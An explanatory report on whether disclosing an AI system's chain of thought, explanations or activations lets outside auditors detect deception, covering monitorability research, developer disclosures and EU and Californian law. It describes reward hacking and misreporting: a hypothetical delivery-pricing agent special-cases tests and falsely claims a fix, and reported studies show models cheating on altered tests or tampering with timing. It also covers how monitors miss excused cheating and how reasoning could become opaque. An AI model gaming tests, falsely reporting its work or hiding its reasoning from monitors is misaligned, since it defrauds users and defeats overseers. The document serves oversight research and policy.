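# Disclosing how AI systems reach decisions: a safeguard against deception and its limits for outside auditors

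## What AI systems disclose, and why it might expose deception

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts human writing well, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes down the rules it uses to reach an answer. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most capable models, people see a model's output but often cannot understand the process behind it, and so have trouble detecting deception. The brief calls this difficulty by its common name, the "black box" problem.

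Disclosure is one proposed remedy for deception, in which the developer gives an external auditor some record of how an AI system reached its decisions. An external auditor is a person or body outside the company that examines the system and reports on it. If the system deceives people, the record might reveal it. How much the auditor can infer from the record depends on how the model came to produce it.

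### How a model writes, and why it writes before it acts

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. Each such calculation is called a forward pass. The text enters as lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer transforms the output of the one before it. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activity, which researchers also call "activations".

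In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up this stack and forward along the text. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed, even for tokens the model has already processed. Without new text, a chain of steps in which each depends on the last can therefore be at most L layers long in a model with L layers. Output from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which the model takes as input on the next pass. After n written tokens, the longest possible chain is roughly n × L layers. Writing down intermediate results similarly lets a person do longer calculations than they could in their head.

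Before it answers or acts, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a working text that can be far longer than the answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety institutes, points out that in the plain form of this training, nobody grades the chain of thought itself, so it affects the grade only through the results it leads to. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

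Many of these models now work as agents, which means that software carries out the commands they write, such as to open a file or run a program, and feeds the results back as more text.

### What a developer can hand over

The chain of thought is the most obvious thing to disclose. It already exists, it is mostly in ordinary language, and the model wrote it before the decision. But developers may show a summary instead of the model's original reasoning text, so an auditor has to ask which version they are providing.

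After an AI system makes a decision, the model or a separate tool can produce an account of it, called an after-the-fact explanation. A chatbot gives one when a user asks, "Why did you say that?" These explanations are easy to produce, but each is a new piece of text whose causes may have little to do with the causes of the decision.

Internal activity is the closest of the three to the computation itself, but the hardest to use. People can't interpret raw activations directly, so auditors need tools to interpret them, and those tools also make errors.

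In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, lists four places where overseers can look for trouble: internal activations, the chain of thought, the system's actions in the world, and messages between AI systems. The list does not include after-the-fact explanations. An auditor should keep the system's actions in view, because a record of reasoning is useful only for what it adds to them. How much an auditor can examine depends on their access, which ranges from inputs and outputs alone up to the weights.

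### A coding agent that recognises its tests

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to repair the function that calculates its delivery charges. Three automatic tests are failing, each of which checks the charge for a particular order, and the agent is told to make them pass. The agent adds a few lines that recognise the three test orders and return the expected charges, without finding the fault. It then reports that it has fixed the calculation and that all tests pass, although every other customer is still charged the wrong amount.

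Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure of success without doing what the measure stands for. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, traces the problem to the feedback. When passing tests is the only signal, code that passes them without doing what the developer intended scores as well as code that does.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often AI models cheat on coding tests. They altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, for instance by requiring a function that identifies prime numbers to reject 7. They told the models to follow the written task and to stop if a test was flawed, so a model could pass only by cheating. When one test was altered, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76 per cent of tasks that involved repairing large, real code bases, but on only 2.9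 per cent of single-file puzzles. One of the four cheating methods the study found was recognising the test inputs, as the delivery agent does, which it calls special-casing.

The delivery agent's final report alone is nearly useless to an auditor, because nothing in its wording separates the true half (the tests pass) from the false half.

The actions are much better evidence. The log shows the agent opening the test file, and the changed code contains three order numbers that don't belong there. An auditor who changes a test order slightly will see a wrong charge. *SpecBench* applies the same idea by measuring the gap Δ = s_val − s_test, where s_val is the pass rate on the tests used to validate the agent's work and s_test is the pass rate on tests held back from the agent. An agent that passes all three visible tests and none of the held-back ones has a gap of 100 percentage points. Programs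 of realistic size leave more room for such tricks, and the gap at the 90th percentile grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

The code alone does not show why the lines are there. The agent may have misread the three orders as special cases that the shop wanted. The chain of thought would be strong evidence of deception if it included the reasoning that the fault is too hard to find, that returning the expected figures will satisfy the tests, and that the user need not know. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) sorts the reasoning behind faked test passes into three kinds: reasoning that makes the manipulation visible, reasoning that gives it a false but respectable purpose, and reasoning that never mentions it and reads like an honest attempt. Only the first kind is much help to a reader who has not looked at the code.

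In the checklist from *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, the auditor first looks for special-casing in the code and uses the transcript only as supporting evidence of intent. If nobody kept a transcript, the auditor records that check as unavailable rather than guessing.

Asking a model to explain itself afterwards may also help expose deception. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes asking o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The code searched for the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3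 consistently said that its hacks were in line with what users wanted, so asking afterwards is not a dependable way to detect deception.

### Deception, and the qualities of a record

For an auditor's purposes, deception is behaviour by an AI system that creates or maintains a false belief in people because doing so serves the system's aim. This definition leaves open whether the system has intentions in the human sense. Two surveys take the same approach. *AI Deception* (2023) counts a system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, and *AI Deception* (2025) looks at whether a system's signals lead people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. An agent that accidentally ran the wrong test file and announced success would create the same false belief as the delivery agent, but it would be mistaken rather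 than deceptive because the false belief did not serve its aim.

Four further terms describe the record, and people who use them loosely get into trouble.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because it learned to imitate human ones, but nothing ties them to how the other model reached its decision. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train models that explain themselves also favours convincing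 explanations over accurate ones.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow a model's chain of thought. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 (unintelligible, or in a different language from the request) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). They separately score coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer. To check their scoring, they damaged good chains of thought in various ways. Putting the text into a code sharply lowered the legibility score. Cutting out the most important step lowered the coverage score but often left legibility intact, so an auditor can't assume that a text that reads smoothly includes the decisive step.

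Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer a given property of a system's behaviour from what it is shown. The monitor, which may be a person but is more often a second AI model, reads the system's reasoning or actions to find misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as monitorable to the extent that it can be caught. Unlike the other three, this quality depends on who is reading and what they are looking for. A chain of thought may leave out most of what happened inside the model and still be monitorable for cheating, if it includes the sentence about fooling the tests.

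Of the four, faithfulness is what an auditor would most like to measure, but measuring it directly would require an independent view of the model's real reasoning. An auditor with that view would have little need for the explanation. Researchers therefore use proxies. A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. This is one reason Emmons and colleagues prefer to ask whether a reader can use the text.

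### The argument for disclosure, premise by premise

The hope that disclosure will expose deception rests on five premises.

1. The deception needs planning. The delivery agent has to work out that the honest repair is beyond it, that a shortcut would pass, and that its report should leave the shortcut out.
2. The planning passes through the record. The agent does this work in its chain of thought and not silently in its activations.
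3. The record is complete and genuine. The auditor has the raw reasoning from the run in question, with nothing missing, tidied or substituted.
4. Someone can read it.
5. The reader notices. The telling sentence may be one among thousands, or may come with an excuse attached.

Each premise can be tested. An auditor can check whether the system manages the same deception without writing out its reasoning, and whether changing the written reasoning changes what the system does. Logs can confirm that the record is complete. Readability can be scored with a rubric like the one Emmons and colleagues use. To test the reader, a researcher can take transcripts from *ImpossibleBench*, in which every pass is known to involve cheating, and count how many a monitor catches.

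It can miss some for simple reasons. In one case from that study, the task was to stop a piece of database software from relying on two outdated option names, but the altered test required the outdated value. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", the practice of keeping old settings working. The monitor accepted this justification. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up the excuse on purpose or misunderstood the task. The first four premises arguably held, since anyone could read the justification in plain English.

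How much each premise matters depends on the finding. If an auditor reads a plan to deceive in a genuine record, the auditor has largely found the deception, whatever is true of other cases. But to infer from a clean record that the system deceived no one, the auditor needs all five premises to be true. An auditor who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, can be only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) sure of all five.

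Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out a similar chain of conditions for monitoring in general. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be readable and faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must add something to watching the actions. They do not claim that the list is exhaustive, but every kind of failure they found in the research literature violates at least one condition. The last condition is a useful caution for auditors, because the reasoning sometimes adds little. In the delivery case, three odd order numbers in the code already expose the behaviour, and the reasoning adds mainly the motive. It would add far more where each action looks innocent on its own.

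The premises are not yet secure enough to rely on heavily by themselves. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) examines what it would take to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, on a model's written reasoning. It concludes that significant technical advances must come first, including ways to establish what harm a model could do without writing out its reasoning.

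### Two reasons to expect intent in the writing

The second premise is the least obvious, since a person planning a fraud need not write the plan down. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a language model might do so.

The first reason a model's written reasoning might expose deception is necessity. Some tasks take a longer chain of dependent steps than a model can complete in one pass through its layers, so it must store intermediate results somewhere. In a standard Transformer, only the text can carry those results back to the lower layers, so the text serves as a form of working memory. If serious deception takes long planning, with several moves to prepare and an overseer to avoid, then some of that planning has to appear in the text.

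This argument shows only that the text carries information the model uses, not that people can understand it, because a model could in principle give words private meanings. For that further claim, Korbak and colleagues rely on the observation that models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and so by default use words in their chains of thought much as people do. The argument also doesn't show that everything relevant will appear in the text. A model might write out the harmless part of a hard task and do the incriminating part, if that part is easy, in its activations.

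Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning also depends on its architecture, which may be changing. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a "looped" design that lets it do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this, but it reports in its documentation that the model is substantially less monitorable than earlier models and can complete a much larger set of tasks without a chain of thought.

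The other reason is models' propensity to write their reasoning down even when they do not need to. Korbak and colleagues report that when models misbehave, their reasoning often shows it explicitly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". METR found something similar with o3. It built an automatic classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones. The flagged chains of thought contained reasoning about reward hacking, in terse and often broken English that people could still follow.

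That result is encouraging, but METR also notes that the reasoning closely resembled what o3 said openly in its output. Because these agents cheated and described the cheating, the result gives an auditor little evidence about a system that conceals the shortcut in its report, which is the main concern here.

Propensity is a habit that training can change. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model might stop writing out its plans if it became aware that someone was reading them, or if training rewarded shorter reasoning. They also say it is unclear how much of what models have disclosed so far comes from necessity and how much from habit. For the delivery agent it is probably habit. A capable model could copy three expected figures into a function without writing a plan, so an auditor who finds no plan in its chain of thought has learned little.

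## Deciding how much access to ask for

How much an auditor can establish about the delivery agent depends on what its developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send the system inputs and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as documentation, training data, code and the results of the developer's own tests.

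Black-box access is enough to prove that the agent took the shortcut, because the auditor can give the agent the task again and test the new code on an altered order. Running a few hundred similar tasks would show how often this happens. But the auditor learns little about motive, and nothing certain about situations they did not try. Casper and colleagues add that black-box auditors cannot study a system's components separately. If the agent behaves well, the reason may be the model itself or a filter that the developer placed around it. METR (2026) was better placed when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model before GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails.

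White-box access lets the auditor train a copy of the model on repair tasks. If the copy finds the fault in the delivery function after a little training, the model probably had the ability all along, and the shortcut looks less like a last resort. The auditor can also search the activations for signs that the model represented its final report as false, although the tools for this make errors. A rerun may differ from the original run because software picks each token partly by chance, so to recover the original activations, the auditor has to feed the run's exact text, including the chain of thought, back through the model. White-box access is therefore much less useful without a complete transcript.

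With outside-the-box access, auditors can learn where the habit came from. Training records may show that the developer rewarded the model only for passing tests, and internal test results may show that the developer already knew about special-casing. The developer wrote most of these materials, and they describe the model in general, not what it did for this shop.

The developer's documents help an auditor judge how far to trust a model's chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two rough proxies for monitorability. One is how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The other is controllability, a model's ability to change what its chain of thought shows when asked, while still doing the task. Some changes to architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement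 learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. Two models' reasoning may look equally candid but deserve different amounts of trust, and an auditor may need the documents to find out why.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

Raw reasoning, the chain of thought as the model wrote it, does not fit neatly into this scheme, which predates the wide use of reasoning models. In practice, it falls between black-box and white-box access. A developer can share it through the same interface as the answers without exposing any weights, but most leading developers withhold it from ordinary customers. An auditor with a customer's account will not get it, so auditors have to request it explicitly.

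The Information reports that Google faced a backlash from users when it followed OpenAI and Anthropic in replacing its models' chains of thought with summaries. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, shows users the full reasoning of its model R1.

Auditors' access varies too. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They had the full chain of thought for three Claude models but not for GPT-5. That makes the comparison uneven, because they could have missed a sentence in GPT-5's reasoning that they would have counted against a Claude model.

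A summary is weaker evidence because it is a separate text, usually written by another model, and it can omit what the original disclosed. Suppose the delivery agent wrote four pages about rounding and weight bands, and one sentence about the user not needing to know. A summary might accurately state that the agent examined the rounding and adjusted the function until the tests passed, but leave out the sentence about the user, which is the one the auditor needed.

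Invented figures can illustrate how much an auditor loses by reading a summary instead of the raw reasoning. Suppose that one run in five involves deception, that the raw reasoning reveals the plan in 80 per cent of deceptive runs, and that honest runs never contain such a plan. An auditor who finds nothing in the raw reasoning should put the chance of deception at 0.04/0.84, or about 5 per cent. If the summariser omits the revealing sentence half the time, the summary reveals the plan in only 40 per cent of deceptive runs. An auditor who finds nothing in the summary should then put the chance at 0.12/0.92, or about 13 per cent.

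Summaries also rule out several tests. A summariser turns broken or half-coded text into fluent prose, so an auditor cannot score how legible the original was. Without the original reasoning, they cannot delete or reword a step and rerun the model to see whether its answer changes. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay on disclosure policy, points out that outsiders have few tools for checking whether a summary matches the original.

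A summary that mentions a plan to deceive is still useful, since a summariser is unlikely to have invented the plan. But the auditor should ask for the original passage before accusing anyone.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, the company monitors all internal tool-using work by Astra models, including their chains of thought. So the raw text exists, at least at OpenAI. A developer that has this text but offers an auditor only summaries is choosing to limit access, and the auditor can ask why.

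### Access to the previous model

Auditors often need to know whether a new model is worse than the last one, which requires the same access to both. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, lacked this access in September 2026 when it examined GPT-6 Astra for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Auditors commonly measure this by counting how often it comes up in a model's reasoning. Apollo did not have access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

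The comparison skipped a generation, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo had earlier found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, against 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. If those figures are right, a change measured from GPT-5.5 could look different from one measured from Sol. They also suggest that Apollo's lack of access was particular to the September test. Running both models on the same tasks is more reliable than using an older percentage, because the tasks and the way of counting may have changed in between. An auditor's request should therefore name the earlier models as well as the new one, and ask for the raw reasoning of each.

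### Twenty-one things a developer could report

Most people will never have an auditor's access and must rely on what developers publish. Davies and Bearman set out to find which published facts would best show whether a model's reasoning is still worth monitoring. They collected 21 candidates from research papers, developers' documents and their own chain of conditions, and scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

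- informativeness, or how much the indicator reveals about monitorability;
- technology readiness, or whether a validated way to measure it exists;
- external verifiability, or whether a third party could check the result without trusting the developer;
- developer tractability, or how easily the developer could collect and report it;
- implementation feasibility, or how likely developers are to agree, given their trade secrets and existing habits.

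They then picked the best candidate for each of their five conditions, instead of the highest scores overall.

| Condition | Chosen (score out of 25) | Not chosen (score out of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning text exists and the model needs it | Third-party access to raw reasoning (22); base architecture specifications (17) | Share of reasoning done outside the text (16); availability of translators for machine-only language (13); detection rate for such language (13); composition of the reasoning data (12) |
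| People can read it | Naturalness (18) | Coverage and length (18) |
| It is faithful | Paraphrasing tests (20); cue-based tests (19); perturbation and necessity tests (19) | Change in faithfulness after training (18); human or AI feedback on the reasoning (14); details of training environments (13); training pressure on the reasoning (12); training aimed at monitorability (11) |
| The monitor catches harm | Detection (19) | Real incidents in which harm got past a monitor (18); the developer's own attempts to defeat its monitors (16) |
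| Reasoning adds to watching actions | Uplift (16) | Computing power per reasoning token (16) |

Naturalness is the average legibility score on the 0-to-4 scale that Emmons and colleagues use. Faithfulness takes three kinds of test because reasoning can mislead in three ways: the model may invent reasons for an answer that was already fixed, use the text to support calculations that the text doesn't show, or hide content in its choice of words. For detection, the developer reports the share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses. Uplift is how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions.

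Naturalness and uplift each tied with another candidate indicator, and Davies and Bearman preferred them as the more direct measures. In the July 2026 version, Davies and then co-author Oliver Guest asked for access to the chain of thought and the four other indicators, but not architecture. Davies and Bearman added architecture in the autumn, after OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable. Their reason was that a chain of thought could give false comfort if the model did much of its reasoning elsewhere.

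Two of the five criteria measure convenience for the developer, which matters for a voluntary public report but much less to an auditor negotiating access. Leaving them out makes little difference to the choice. Adding up only the scores for informativeness, readiness and verifiability keeps the same candidates ahead under every condition and breaks both ties, although the change in faithfulness after training then scores the same as two of the three chosen tests.

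The more important difference between a public report and an audit concerns training pressure on the reasoning. Davies and Bearman give this indicator the top score for informativeness, because training pressure is the best-documented cause of disguised reasoning, but the lowest for external verifiability. An auditor who can read training records and question staff can check it more easily, and should ask about it even though it is a poor public indicator.

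The scores are rough. Davies and Bearman defined only the values 1 and 5, so the scores in between reflect their own judgement. One of them assigned the scores and the other reviewed them, but they used no independent raters. They also asked about ten researchers whether the top scores seemed reasonable and whether anything important was missing. They describe the exact rankings as indicative, and a one-point gap, such as the one between detection and real incidents, means little.

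### What the three leading developers report

Davies and Bearman then compared the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. They graded each indicator as full, partial or not reported. A partial grade typically means the developer covers only one domain or method, publishes in a research paper rather than in the model's system card, or gives summaries where raw data is needed. The table below gives their grades, with examples of what each developer provides.

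| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Partial: would "generally seek" to share highly relevant architecture details with evaluators | Partial: gave METR raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol | Partial: may grant access to raw reasoning for a specific purpose |
| Naturalness | Partial: its own measures of legibility | Partial: its own measures of legibility | Partial: uses the proposed 0–4 score |
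| Faithfulness | Partial: scores for unfaithful thinking in an automated audit | Partial: its own evaluations | Partial: separate research papers, not its regular safety reports |
| Detection | Partial: results on several adversarial datasets | Partial: overall rates in ordinary conditions, separate scores in adversarial ones | Partial: results from public tests and an internal code base |
| Uplift | Full: one sabotage test, with and without the reasoning | Full: in system cards since GPT-5.4 Thinking | Full: monitors with actions only, reasoning only, and both |

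No company reports all five indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible, because at least one company has reported each. That conclusion is generous, since for four of them, no company has reported everything. The missing parts may be the difficult ones, and for access and architecture they are also the most commercially sensitive.

Even the full grades do not allow comparisons between companies, because each company picks its own tasks, conditions and measures. A higher uplift figure at one of them may reflect easier tasks. The results come mostly from private tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat the comparison with deeper access. They avoid prescribing particular tests, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to a known benchmark,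 but this also lets each company keep measuring in its own way.

### Proposals that reach further

Publishing a bad result does not oblige a company to act on it. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra drew considerable public criticism, but the company released the model anyway, as Davies and Bearman point out.

Three other proposals deal more directly with the causes. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025) point to competition. Reasoning in ordinary language is a bottleneck, so a company that removed it might gain a more efficient or more capable model, and a company that kept it might fall behind. Davies and Bearman draw on this work when they argue that shared reporting would reassure each company that its rivals were also accepting this disadvantage.

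Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by Greenblatt, Westover and Finnveden, would have companies report before a product exists. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that may never be released. Companies would publish externally verified information about how much their architectures allow models to reason outside the text. The suggested measure is "opaque serial depth", the longest calculation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Companies would also share their evidence on monitorability about every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Finally, they would publish a policy on which architectures worry them, what evidence would reassure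 them, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

The proposal also accounts for the sensitivity of architecture. Instead of seeing the design, outsiders could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims to the outside reviewer. If a developer refuses to share architecture documents, an auditor could ask for the same arrangement. This is weaker than inspecting the design because it depends on employees who know the truth and are willing to come forward.

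Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan go beyond disclosure in "The case for reasoning transparency" (2026), a Google DeepMind essay published by the DeepMind Institute. As Davies and Bearman summarise it, Shah and Dragan want better measurement, closer scrutiny of training that might encourage opaque reasoning, and commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its systems had not become harder to monitor, whereas the other schemes rely on outsiders to notice a decline and object to it.

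Davies and Bearman's list is the easiest for an auditor of a single product to use, because it fits into the system cards that developers already publish. It is less useful for a prototype in internal use, which Redwood's proposal does cover. Such a prototype could deceive the company's own staff long before any system card exists.

### Publishing the reasoning or restricting it

Davies and Bearman acknowledge two legitimate reasons for developers to be reluctant to publish raw reasoning for anyone to check. Rival companies could train their own models on the text and so copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Models also sometimes write dangerous information in their reasoning that they leave out of the answer, for example while working out whether to refuse a request.

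The Frontier Model Forum also worries that publishing the reasoning would create pressure to sanitise it. If a customer posted the delivery agent's sentence about fooling the tests and it spread, the company's quickest remedy would be to train the model not to write such sentences. The model might then keep cheating without revealing it in its chain of thought, and auditors would lose their best evidence.

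The Forum represents companies with a commercial interest in secrecy, but its argument does not depend on who makes it. A model's reasoning is useful largely because nobody has trained the model to make it presentable. Showing that reasoning to a large public audience gives the developer a reason to start training the model to do so.

Davies and Bearman respond by proposing to limit access to qualified third parties: evaluators embedded in the companies, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. In one precedent, several developers shared internal models and raw reasoning with METR, under agreed terms, for a pilot risk assessment. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes also giving full reasoning to businesses that use AI in critical applications. That would help the delivery shop, which has the strongest interest in reading its own agent's reasoning,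 but it would also give the text to many more people who could copy it.

Technology may make restricted access safer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Carly Tryens describes secure enclaves as a middle ground "between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'". An enclave is a sealed computing environment in which an auditor can run agreed checks on material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for model weights, with the developer hosting the model and auditors running white-box methods on it through an interface that prevents copying.

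Restricted access deals well with copying and dangerous content. It deals less fully with sanitising, because a developer that expects an embarrassing audit has some of the same incentives to tidy up the system's reasoning as one that expects embarrassing headlines. The public also has to take the auditor's word. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to rely on that. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict would therefore rest largely on private judgement, and other researchers could not criticise it or build standards from it.

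The most extreme version of this position is "total research transparency", which Cotra discusses in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed it in a plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Roughly, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. This would give auditors all the access they could want, but it assumes an arms-control treaty that does not exist.

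Cotra's objection is strongest against secret methods and secret results, and developers can publish both without publishing the transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies develop and publish standard monitorability evaluations and report their models' scores. Auditors can publish the tests they ran, how many transcripts they read and who selected them, while keeping the transcripts confidential. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results. For example, "We found no sign of deception in the model's reasoning" is much stronger evidence if the auditor read the raw text of every run than if they read summaries chosen by the developer.

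## Legal rights and contract terms that govern access

A developer can refuse most requests for access unless a law or contract requires it to agree. A person who loses out from an automated decision, such as a rejected loan application, wants to know the reasons for it, while an auditor or regulator wants to examine the system across many decisions, including those nobody has complained about. European law gives the individual a right to an explanation and gives regulators considerable powers, but independent auditors still mostly depend on developers inviting them.

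### What a person can demand about a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them (Article 15(1)(h)). That phrase could mean anything from one vague sentence to the source code. The EU Court of Justice clarified it in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

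An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed little, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet this duty by providing a complex formula or a description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

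The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, and a language model's after-the-fact explanation may be clear without being faithful. Following the Court's suggestion about different data, a lender could avoid relying on the model's explanation by rerunning the decision many times with a higher income in the application and counting how often the answer changes.

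The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not require a company to hand over a model's raw reasoning, and pages of it would probably fail the intelligibility test. The GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and a model's reasoning about a loan applicant would contain some of that data. An applicant could argue that this right covers the passages about them, but the court did not decide the point.

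Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people who rely on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That organisation is often the developer's customer and may never have seen the system's raw reasoning.

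The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. The postponement does not mention Article 86, but it covers the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The right will therefore probably be of little use before December 2027.

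Neither right would help the customers whom the shop overcharged for delivery. An ordinary pricing function calculated their charges, and overpaying by a few euros is very unlikely to count as a serious effect in law.

### What regulators can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to supply its technical documentation, safety test results and any further information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating an EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can demand access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

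Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties.

These articles do not mention raw reasoning, but their wording is broad enough that the Commission could probably obtain it, since a model's reasoning is often the most direct evidence of how the model behaves in a test. The power belongs to the Commission, so an outside auditor benefits only if the Commission appoints them.

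The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to what an auditor needs. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test each model before release. They may skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

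Signatories agree that, after release, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test the model and publish in good faith. The code is the only one of these instruments that explicitly includes chains of thought in outsiders' access, but it does not specify the raw text. The developer also sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. An evaluator it turns away has no right to sue under the code but can complain to the Commission, which can consider the refusal when judging the developer's compliance with the Act.

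American state law relies on public disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. A developer that redacts a document to protect trade secrets or security must keep the original for five years and must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, so an auditor can at least see that something is missing.

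SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. Developers must report such deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The delivery agent's false report falls far below this threshold, so its developer would not have to report it under this provision.

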